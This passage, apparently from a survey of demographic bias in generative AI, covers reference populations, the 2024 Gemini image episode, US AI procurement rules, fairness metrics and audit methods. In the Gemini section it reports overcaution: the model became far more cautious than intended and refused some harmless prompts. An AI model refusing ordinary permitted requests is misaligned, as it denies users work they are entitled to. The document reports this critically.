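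| Current figures | Depends on the country; 28% women in the American count that Oesterling and colleagues cite | Nigerian nursing figures, with nearly all nurses Black | No answer, because current figures describe today's army |
| Training data | The mix in pictures with captions about CEOs | The mix in what may be very few pictures | The mix in wartime photographs, films and games |
| Historical fact | No answer, because the prompt names no time or place | The place is fixed but the year is not, so current local figures apply | Almost entirely white men |
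| User's target | Whatever the user declares | Whatever the user declares | Whatever the user declares, including a deliberately unhistorical cast |

Equal shares gives a defensible answer for the CEO but absurd racial mixes in the other two columns. Equal shares could still be reasonable for the nurse's gender, for example if a Lagos hospital wanted to recruit more men. A single prompt may therefore need one reference for gender and another for race.

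The reference population depends as much on the details of the prompt as on the choice of principle. If a prompt for German soldiers in 1943 is changed to ask for German soldiers in 2026, the reference is today's German army, in which women serve. If it is changed to ask for American soldiers in 1943, the reference includes Black men, who served in segregated units. A prompt for a nurse in London requires British figures. If the prompt gives no location, the reference has to be the user's country, the whole world or a guess.

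Large countries dominate a worldwide reference population, so choosing one is not neutral. Suppose women run 28% of the companies in one country and 10% in another that has twice as many companies. The pooled figure is 16%, which is wrong for both countries.

The comparison also depends on how categories are defined. "CEO" could mean the head of any business or only of a large corporation, and the share of women may differ between the two. Race is harder to handle. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the categories in the American labour statistics overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. For example, a Hispanic worker may also count as White. If an analyst moves such workers into a separate Hispanic category, the White share falls even though the workforce has not changed.

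Some targets cannot come from these figures, because the tables that van der Linden and colleagues used give no numbers for non-binary people or for intersectional groups such as Black women. The categories also change over time. The researchers had to rename or replace several occupations from an earlier study because the Bureau had retired them.

### The Gemini episode of February 2024

Google faced the conflict between a varied default and historical accuracy when it added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. The app soon produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

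Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. According to Raghavan, someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people, but someone who asked for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

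Raghavan described two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff that NPR obtained and Michigan Public (2024) reported. He promised changes to product guidelines, launch procedures and testing.

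According to Google, the company intended to vary the people shown by default and to follow history where the prompt called for it, but the system failed to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. That is a reason not to use one reference population for every prompt, but it doesn't settle what the default should be for an ordinary prompt.

Google began to bring back pictures of people about six months later, on 28 August 2024, as Axios reported in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's announcement, *New in Gemini*, offered them first to paying users in English, with a new model, Imagen 3. Google said it had improved its technology and testing, and it continued to block photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. Specialist teams outside the development team evaluated representation in Imagen 4, released in 2025,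 but the model card gives no results. Google later set a shutdown date of 17 August 2026 for all Imagen models and told developers to switch to its Nano Banana models, according to Firebase's migration guide.

By default, an early Nano Banana model produced a very different mix of people from the model that caused the trouble. Balestri tested plain prompts on the version of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image available in January 2026, and a classifier labelled 95.9% of the people as white and none as Black or Asian. For OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, it labelled 96.9% as white and 2.4% as Black.

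These shares are far from equal and do not resemble the population of the world or the United States. Race classifiers make mistakes, but only a great many mistakes could explain a result this lopsided. Balestri used Google's programming interface rather than the Gemini app, so the figures may not reflect what app users saw. They also do not show why the default changed.

### Government rules on neutrality and representation

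The US government has entered the dispute through its rules for buying AI. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user prompts the model for those judgments or can readily see them.

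The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology and lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of it. Its first example is an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which fits Gemini's behavior in February 2024. The argument for the order is that a government should not spend public money on tools that sacrifice accuracy to a social agenda. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate what private companies sell to other customers.

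The principles clearly favor historical fact for the German soldier, but they are much less clear about the CEO. A developer who raises the share of women in the model's outputs from 10% to 28%, to match the workforce, has manipulated the outputs if the baseline is the training data but corrected them if it is the workforce. The order does not specify a baseline. It lets companies meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their judgments, for example by publishing the standing instructions they give a model, so an openly declared target might be acceptable.

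The order also applies less directly to images than its examples suggest, because it defines a language model as one that produces text. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance that followed on 11 December, tells agencies to apply its documentation rules to image tools "where practicable". For language models, it requires contract terms on both principles and a way for users to report violations. Agencies must request basic documents about the model and may ask for more, such as the results of the company's own bias tests. The guidance sets no target for group shares. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

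Contract wording has changed several times since then. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, published a first draft clause in March 2026. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that this draft named DEI as an example of forbidden dogma and asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft dropped the mention of DEI but required contractors to ensure compliance.

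The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and is milder. It drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. GSA issued the clause as an interim policy, with formal rulemaking and another round of public comment to follow.

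The executive order and the guidance remain in force alongside the clause. A Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 reminded purchasing officials that compliance is mandatory and gave them template contract language, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

Critics disagree about whether the rules are too strict or too weak. Technology companies objected to parts of the June draft, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Hickok (2026) complained that the December guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The final GSA clause relieved some of those who had commented on the drafts, but they still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

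Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to use data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An ordinary image generator is not a high-risk system under the Act, and Article 10 does not specify who should appear in its pictures. In the United States, the December guidance allows agencies to ask vendors what they changed in a model to comply with foreign regulation, which could include the Act.

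## Criteria for how well each group is portrayed

A model may draw the intended half of all surgeons as women but still give the men lifelike, varied faces and the women blurred or nearly identical ones. Criteria for portrayal detect this by comparing the outputs for each group with real examples of that group.

### Equalized generative treatment

Under equalized generative treatment, a criterion that Vérine and colleagues introduced, a model must imitate every group about equally well. They measure imitation with an f-divergence, a number for how far apart two distributions are. If p(x) is the probability of an example x in the real data and q(x) is its probability in the model's outputs, then

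D = sum over all x of q(x) × f(p(x) / q(x))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and never negative. An extra term covers real examples that the model never produces. The choice of f determines the measure, and one such measure is the total variation distance that underlies MPR.

Let D(a) be the divergence between the real data for group a and the outputs that depict group a. A model satisfies equalized generative treatment if

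|D(a) − D(b)| ≤ δ for every pair of groups a and b

Vérine and colleagues give a toy example with numbers in place of pictures. Negative numbers are one group and positive numbers the other. Each group makes up half of the real data, and the real values cluster around −0.5 and 0.5. Each candidate model is a single bell curve, which they rescale on either side of zero so that exactly half of its outputs fall in each group. Every model therefore satisfies both equal shares and matching shares. They compare each model's outputs with the real data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for no overlap. Among the models with an overall divergence of 1, one has a divergence of about 1 for each group. Others have 0.02 for one group and 1.98 for the other, which means they imitate one group almost perfectly and the other hardly at all.

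This can happen because, once the shares match, the overall divergence is the average of the group divergences, weighted by share. The general theorem uses the same fact. With n equally common groups and an overall divergence of ε, one group can have a divergence of ε + γ(n − 1)/n while every other group has ε − γ/n. The average is still ε, but the first group's divergence is γ higher than that of the others. The gap γ can be any amount below ε, as long as no group's divergence exceeds the measure's maximum.

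The averaging limits the possible disparity, although Vérine and colleagues describe it as arbitrarily large. A group's divergence cannot exceed the overall divergence divided by the group's share of the outputs. This limit is twice the overall figure for a group that makes up half of the outputs, and 25 times the overall figure for a group that makes up 4%. A low overall divergence therefore gives large groups some protection but small groups very little. The theorem shows that lopsided models exist, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them.

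### Precision and recall by group

To test ordinary models, Vérine and colleagues measured two properties of the outputs for each group. Precision, a measure of realism, is the fraction of outputs that fall within the range of the real examples. Recall, a measure of variety, is the fraction of real examples that fall within the range of the outputs. A model that returned the same flawless portrait of a woman every time would have a precision of 100% for women and a recall near zero. Both measures rely on a separate program that turns each picture or text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar items are close together.

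Overall scores can hide differences in how well each group is portrayed. In one experiment, researchers generated two sets of faces with fixed shares of men and women, then added visual noise to reduce realism and duplicated pictures to reduce variety. They made these changes mildly to both groups in the first set, and only to the men in the second.

| Pictures degraded | Precision: all | Precision: men | Precision: women | Recall: all | Recall: men | Recall: women |
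|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 79% | 74% | 72% | 60% | 48% | 45% |
| Men only | 77% | 67% | 96% | 60% | 2% | 91% |

Unaltered models also had gaps, though smaller ones. For images, the team tested two versions of a diffusion model, VP and VE, on face photographs, 56% of which were of women. With the group shares fixed, precision differed between men and women by up to 3.2 percentage points, and recall by up to 9.7.

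The gaps were much larger for text. The team had four small language models write short Wikipedia-style biographies and compared them with real ones. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 had a precision of 78% for women and 53% for men, and a recall of 72% for women and 87% for men. Its biographies of women resembled real ones more often than its biographies of men did, but they covered less of the range found on Wikipedia.

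In both tests, precision was usually higher for women and recall higher for men. Vérine and colleagues describe this as a difference between minority and majority groups. That description fits the biographies, about three quarters of which are of men, but not the photographs, most of which are of women.

### Training on the worst-modelled group

Equalized treatment can raise a model's overall divergence. Suppose two groups are equally common, and the lowest divergence that any available model can reach is 0.1 for one and 0.4 for the other. A model that reached both would have an overall divergence of 0.25. Exact equalized treatment requires the same divergence for both groups, so the overall divergence must be at least 0.4. Vérine and colleagues prove in general that, if the shares match, the overall divergence under equalized treatment is at least the lowest achievable divergence for the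 hardest group, minus the tolerance δ.

In this example, the model portrays the easier group worse and the harder group no better. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a serious objection to equality as a goal in itself.

Min-max fine-tuning, the training method that Vérine and colleagues recommend, partly avoids the objection. At each step, the program computes the model's error on each group and updates the model only on the group with the largest error. It uses a running average of the errors so that one unusual batch does not change the choice of group. For diffusion models, it picks the worst group separately at each noise level. The aim is to make the worst group's divergence as low as possible, and making another group worse does not help achieve that. For the same reason, min-max training does not guarantee equal treatment, and it could leave the two groups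 above at 0.1 and 0.4.

The two image models responded differently. These are the results with the shares of men and women matched to the photographs:

| Model | Precision: men | Precision: women | Recall: men | Recall: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP, before | 95.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| VP, after min-max | 96.8% | 96.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| VE, before | 95.9% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| VE, after min-max | 96.9% | 97.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

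Min-max training nearly eliminated the VP model's recall gap between men and women, but mostly by reducing variety among the men. Variety among the women also fell slightly. In the VE model, recall rose for both groups, so min-max training does not always reduce variety.

The choice of divergence also matters. Vérine and colleagues rank methods by the gap in precision plus recall. When they gave the VE model equal shares, min-max training cut this combined gap from 1.8 points to 0.3, but the precision gap grew from 0.4 to 2.0 points and the recall gap stayed at just over 2. The combined gap shrank because the men's advantage in precision offset the women's advantage in recall.

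Improvements for text were modest. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the precision gap fell from 25 points to 22 and the recall gap from 15 to 13. Min-max training gave the smallest combined gap in two of the four language models. In the other two, a simpler method did slightly better, either giving more weight to underrepresented groups during training or stating the gender in the prompt.

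### Flattening

A group can also appear often and realistically while its members always look or sound the same. Researchers call this flattening. It matters especially when companies and social scientists use language models in place of human participants, because they usually want to know how much people's views vary.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared answers from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with those from 3,200 American participants. The study covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. In July and August 2023, Wang et al. prompted the models to answer as a person with each identity. The questions asked for free text, for example on immigration or on what it is like to be a woman in American society. The study collected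 100 answers per question for each group and source.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and by nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When asked about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Human participants also described disputes over who counts as non-binary, and one participant used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and even then only the count of unusual phrases reached the human level.

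The researchers also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers about life with that identity were mostly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because web text rarely identifies its author's group, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders.

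The claim that the pretraining objective causes flattening by favouring the likeliest answer is doubtful, because that objective favours matching the frequencies in the training text, including those of rare answers. Flattening may instead arise because the text that mentions a group covers a narrower range of views than its members hold, and later training may narrow the answers further.

More recent language models still understate how much people with the same attributes differ. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey and asked the models 15 attitude questions. The attributes in the descriptions predicted 19% of the variance in people's answers, but 73% in GPT-5-mini's and 70% in Gemini's. Rerunning the same description added only 12% as much variation as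 the attributes left unexplained among people. Some human variation is random error, but the gap persisted even when the researchers assumed that half of the variance was error. Both models are small and date from 2025, so the finding may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

More variety does not always improve a portrayal. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, most of them open-weight, and reports that some gave richly varied answers that fell outside the range of human answers. This is a failure of precision in terms of Vérine and colleagues' measures.

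A model's own answers can also vary little while its predictions of how different groups would answer exaggerate the differences between them. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and asked others to predict what members of a given group would see. Using only the words, a classifier could tell extroverts' own answers from introverts' 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It could tell people's predictions for the two groups apart 77% of the time, and GPT-4o mini's 99.9% of the time. Answers from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 varied less than people's at every temperature tested, and fine-tuning on participants' answers did not eliminate the stereotyping.

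Fairness between groups depends on whether models understate the variety within some groups more than within others. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that language models described socially subordinate groups, particularly racial ones, more uniformly than dominant groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports less varied self-descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas (imagined people whom a model plays) than for other ethnic groups. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas from three models with human-written answers and found that the models disproportionately emphasized racial markers.

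In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 150 prompts 100 times each on Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. In all three models, pictures of people whom a classifier labelled as Black resembled one another more than pictures within other racial groups did. Stable Diffusion's white faces were more alike than its Asian ones, so the white group was not always the most varied. Of the three models, Stable Diffusion also produced the widest range of skin tones but the most similar pictures overall, which suggests that variety in one feature is a poor guide to variety in the rest.

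### Biased references and embeddings

Equalized generative treatment takes the real data for each group as the standard, so any bias in that data carries over to the criterion. If nearly every reference photograph of a Middle Eastern man shows a beard, a model that draws only bearded men, like those in the sample that AlDahoul and colleagues inspected, can still score well for that group. A defender can answer that the criterion measures whether the model imitates some groups' data better than others', and that choosing good reference data is a separate task, as it is for group shares. Comparing outputs with what members of a group say about themselves, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids much of the problem but requires recruiting people from every group.

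Embeddings can also introduce bias. A face-recognition program trained mostly on white faces may tell them apart better than Black faces, which would make generated Black faces seem more alike than they are. Mucher and colleagues compared generated pictures only with one another, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the similarity is real. Running real photographs through the same program would help measure this bias.

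Similarity scores for text can depend on its length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, eight times the change Liu had reported. Length had almost no effect with one of two other embedding programs, but it did with the other. Portrayals of a group could therefore look more alike merely because a model writes longer texts about that group. Comparing texts of similar length removed the spurious result.

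This objection is strongest when embeddings are the only basis for comparing groups. It does not undermine the broader finding that models vary less than people, because Zhao and colleagues counted words in answers with a fixed number of items, and Suchecki and Florès analysed answers to survey questions. Wang and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on embeddings, the number of answer categories covered. However, participants sorted their own answers while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, which could account for some of the difference.

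Small samples also inflate the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports a median rise of 29% when the sample fell from 600 images to 50, with the same model and data. FID can therefore make a model's portrayal of intersectional groups, which usually have the fewest pictures, look worse than it is. Vérine and colleagues reduced this risk in their image tests by using 20,000 generated pictures of each gender.

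Their precision figures have a different problem. After min-max training with matched shares, the VP model's precision was 96.8% for men and 96.7% for women but 89.4% overall. If these were true fractions of the same samples, the overall figure could not be lower than both group figures. The estimated range of real examples evidently changes when the groups are pooled. Gaps of a few points are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, though the 25-point gap in the biographies is harder to dismiss. Scoring one half of a group's real examples against the other half would show how large a gap the method itself produces.

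## Measuring who appears in generated images and texts

An audit estimates how often a model depicts each demographic group by sampling its outputs. The auditor chooses prompts, runs each one many times, labels the people in the outputs, compares each group's share with a reference distribution, and reports the uncertainty. A mistake at any step can produce a false skew or hide a real one.

### Choosing prompts and sampling outputs

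Small changes in a prompt can change who appears. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compares two kinds of prompt for the same 67 occupations in Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role. With only 67 pictures for each kind of prompt, chance could produce a gap nearly that large. The prompt's language can also matter. *BAFIS* (2026) reports less gender bias for German prompts than for English ones in most job categories.

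The measured skew also depends on how many people are in the picture. Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, drew 25 prompts from university lecture topics and generated 500 pictures with GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4. Single-person pictures showed mostly male and mostly light-skinned people, while groups were generally mixed, so an auditor who tested only group scenes would have missed the skew.

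Each output should come from a separate session. If someone asks a chatbot for 100 worker profiles in one conversation, the model can adjust later profiles to balance earlier ones, so each demographic group's share describes that list and not the model's output distribution. For this reason, Van der Linden and colleagues sent every request separately.

The standard error measures how much a share typically varies by chance from one sample to the next. For a true share p and n outputs, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 images and a true share of 50%, that is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual margin of error is about two standard errors, and about 95% of samples give a share within that margin of the true one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 images.

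The formula doesn't work when a group never appears, because it gives an error of zero. A common rule for this case is that the group's true share is probably below 3/n, where n is the number of outputs. If none of 100 pictures shows an older woman, for example, the true share could still be as high as 3%. Balestrio's classifier found no Black people in 1,600 pictures from Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, so the share it would label as Black is probably below about 0.2%.

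More images do not make up for too few prompts. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 70.6% of Balestrio's 1,600 pictures, with a standard error of about 1 point for the four prompts used. But the shares for those prompts were 99.2%, 92.0%, 63.7% and 27.5%. If the four are treated as a sample of all the plain ways to ask for a person, the standard error of their average is about 16 points.

### Labelling errors and how to correct them

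Most image audits use an attribute classifier, a program that guesses each person's apparent gender, race or age. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time, both for members of a group and for everyone else, and the group appears in 100 of 1,000 pictures. The classifier finds 90 of those 100 but also wrongly adds 90 of the other 900. The audit therefore counts 180 pictures of the group, or 18%, nearly twice its true share of 10%.

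In general, if t is the true share, s is the fraction of the group's members whom the classifier labels correctly, and e is the fraction of other people whom it wrongly labels as members, then

measured share = t × s + (1 − t) × e

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (measured share − e) / (s − e)

In the example, the correction gives (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true share. A classifier with equal error rates makes a skewed model look fairer than it is, because it pulls measured shares towards 50%. A true share of 90% is measured as 82%, while a true share of 50% is still measured as 50%.

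The correction also enlarges the sampling error, because it divides that error by s − e. With 100 pictures, the standard error of the corrected share in the example is 4.8 points, compared with 3 points if the labels were perfect.

Even accurate classifiers can give misleading estimates of a group's share of generated images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid people to label about 9,000 generated faces from each of two image models and compared the labels with several classifiers' output. A gender classifier with about 97% accuracy still misestimated one model's share by 4.98% of its value, or about 3 points on a share of 60%. Their correction, which builds on the formula above, reduced the error to 0.62%. They point out that three earlier methods for making image models fairer had reported improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, all smaller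 than the uncorrected error of 4.98%.

The correction works only if the auditor knows the classifier's accuracy on the kind of picture under test, and accuracy on photographs may not carry over to images from new models. A study of attractiveness supports this concern. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) scored faces from 27 image systems with programs trained on ratings of real faces. Between Midjourney versions 6 and 8, the programs' scores showed the faces' lead in attractiveness over photographs falling from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations, while human raters saw it grow from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. Judging gender or race is different from judging attractiveness, but an auditor should still check a sample by hand for each new generator.

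Balestrio used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, and treated its labels as consistent proxies for appearance. Very lopsided results limit how large its labelling errors could be. If DeepFace labelled 10% of men as women, even an all-male set would appear to be 10% women, but it labelled only 0.8% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a human being" as women. Likewise, a program that missed 10% of women could not have found 99.5% women in Gemini's pictures of "someone". The figures for race are less reliable, because DeepFace could still have labelled many people from a smaller group as white.

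Labelling text requires different methods. Van der Linden and colleagues had models fill in a gender and an ethnicity for each worker, so nobody had to guess. In stories, pronouns are a useful sign of gender, but a program must first work out which character each one refers to. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, checked such a program against 200 stories they had labelled by hand. The program scored 0.95 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

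### What apparent race and gender can mean

A generated person has no ancestry or identity beyond what the output shows, so a label such as "Black" or "woman" records how a viewer or a program classifies the picture. Such labels are enough to study what audiences see, but they are hard to compare with census figures, in which people state their own race.

The mismatch is clearest for Hispanic people, who can have any appearance. Mucher and colleagues had two researchers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the same 300 pictures, then measured agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.79 between the researchers and averaged 0.72 between them and Gemini, but it was only 0.46 for the Hispanic label. In 59% of the disagreements over that label, the alternative was "White". A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because the pictures have no correct label.

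Binary gender labels leave out non-binary people. DeepFace labels every face as a man or a woman. Entezami and colleagues instead labelled pictures by hand and added a category for androgynous people. This records ambiguity but cannot count non-binary people, many of whom do not look androgynous. Text could state a non-binary identity directly, but only two of the 23,800 animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected used "they" for a single animal.

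Racial categories also leave people out. Mucher and colleagues put Native Americans and Pacific Islanders into "other", partly because general classifiers are less reliable for them. Van der Linden and colleagues generated worker profiles, fewer than 1% of which listed more than one race, although the labour statistics imply that about a third of American cooks have more than one label.

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories and can show differences within them. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the skin of people labelled as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast's. Two models could therefore draw the same number of Black people, with one consistently giving them lighter skin. But lighting and make-up affect these measurements. Balestrio found darker average skin tones for women than for men and suggests that blush and warm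 make-up account for part of the difference.

### Comparing with a reference and reporting the result

An auditor can report the gap for each group in percentage points or combine the gaps into a single distance. Mucher and colleagues used the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Multi-group proportional representation (MPR) extends the comparison to intersectional groups. The average distance from US census data was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. A single distance doesn't show which groups are over- or underrepresented. Flux and Imagen generated too many white people, while Stable Diffusion generated too few.

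The reference population used for comparison can change the size of a skew without changing its direction. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six language models each create an American CEO 30 times. Women made up 77–100% of the characters, depending on the model. The lowest figure is 44 points above women's share of current chief executives, which they put at 33%, but only 27 points above equal shares. With 30 runs, the margin of error for a share of 77% is about 15 points, so women were clearly overrepresented by either standard. For other prompts, the choice of reference can determine whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. *BAFIS* reports that all but one of its image models drew fewer men in technical and engineering jobs than German employment figures would imply.

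Auditors also need to state the model version, the date, the settings and the exact prompts. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest rerunning their study with different wording, but companies have since retired some of the models they tested.

To show bias to a general audience, *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, 2026) blended many Stable Diffusion XL portraits for each prompt into one composite face. In a study of 291 Americans, the composites communicated bias as well as a data table did and took about a third less time to view. However, a composite cannot show how large a majority is. Six of the 40 composites looked female, but this does not mean that 15% of the portraits did.

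### Plain prompts in two image generators

For an audit published in February 2026, Balestrio collected 3,200 pictures from the versions of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January. Balestrio used the default settings except for a fixed picture size, and discarded no pictures. Each of the four prompts asked for a photorealistic person without specifying gender, race, age or job.

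| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Wording had a large relative effect on Gemini, with men falling from 13.5% of the pictures for "a human being" to 0.5% for "someone", although Balestrio emphasizes that the effect was negligible. Ranking the four prompts by the share of men also gives the same order for both models, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 24. The two models may have learned similar associations for these words and differ mainly in how strongly they favour women overall.

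Both models drew almost only people whom DeepFace labelled as white. They also mostly drew young adults, with an average apparent age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and rarely drew children or old people. For the prompt "a person", the average skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, was 5.1 for Gemini and 3.5 for GPT, so the label "white" covered noticeably different complexions.

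Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male bias, which an outside audit cannot test.

### Worker profiles in 41 occupations

Van der Linden and colleagues audited GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They report generating 10,000 profiles per occupation with each model, except DeepSeek, for which they generated 1,000. That adds up to about 1.27 million profiles, less than the paper's stated total of 1.5 million, but either number is ample for estimating each demographic group's share. They used the same template and the default temperature for every request.

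The researchers distinguish modal from distributional generation. A modal model gives nearly everyone in an occupation the same attribute, as if it had been asked for the most typical worker. A distributional model spreads its outputs over several groups, though not necessarily in the right proportions. One way to tell them apart is the share of the most common group. Another is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly outputs are spread:

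H = −(sum over groups of p × log₂ p)

For two genders, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90/10 split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. Average entropy across occupations was 0.66 in the labour statistics, 0.45 for Gemini, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral. The models produced much less gender variety than the workforce has.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads profiles across groups, but not whether each group's share is accurate. With four racial groups, the maximum is 2 bits. Gemini's average of 1.26 nearly matched the workforce's 1.32, yet it underrepresented white workers by 44 percentage points in the median occupation. For some jobs, Gemini still gave nearly every profile the same race, making 99.9% of housekeepers and 96.0% of cooks Hispanic.

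A further analysis separates a uniform shift from stereotype exaggeration. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the workers in three occupations. A model with a uniform shift might depict them as 30%, 60% and 90%. A model that exaggerates stereotypes might depict them as 5%, 50% and 95%, which makes the occupations more segregated but would be missed by a comparison of averages, because the average is still 50%.

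Van der Linden and colleagues separated shift from exaggeration by plotting each group's share of the profiles against its share of the workforce, with one point per occupation, and fitting a curve. The shift is the gap between the curve and the workforce share at the median occupation, and the steepness of the curve shows exaggeration. A positive exaggeration score means the model widens existing differences between occupations.

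| Model | Most common gender, median share | Most common race, median share | Shift, women (points) | Exaggeration, women | Shift, Black workers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99% | 79% | +10.7 | +0.17 | −10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 62% | −7.6 | +0.05 | −10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 97% | +9.1 | +0.19 | −10.6 |
| Mistral-medium | 100% | 86% | +6.9 | +0.18 | −11.1 |

The shift for Black workers is the most consistent result. They make up about 11% of the median occupation, so a drop of 11 points leaves almost none. Their exaggeration score is negative because they were missing even from most jobs where they are relatively common, not because the models softened a stereotype, as a negative score would normally mean. Exceptions include GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers.

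The shift for women is much less reliable. It is −6.1 points with all four models pooled, although three of the models have positive shifts and the paper also reports that women were modestly overrepresented on average. When a model portrays most occupations as almost entirely male or female, the fitted curve is close to a step, and its height at the median depends heavily on a few occupations near the middle. The result for the median occupation may therefore be a poor guide to the others.

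In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated profiles had the gender that is the minority in that job. In 20 of those 27, most profiles were women. For example, 85% of the software developers Gemini generated were women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Such reversals do not necessarily add variety, because the profiles can still be concentrated on one gender.

### Animal characters in stories

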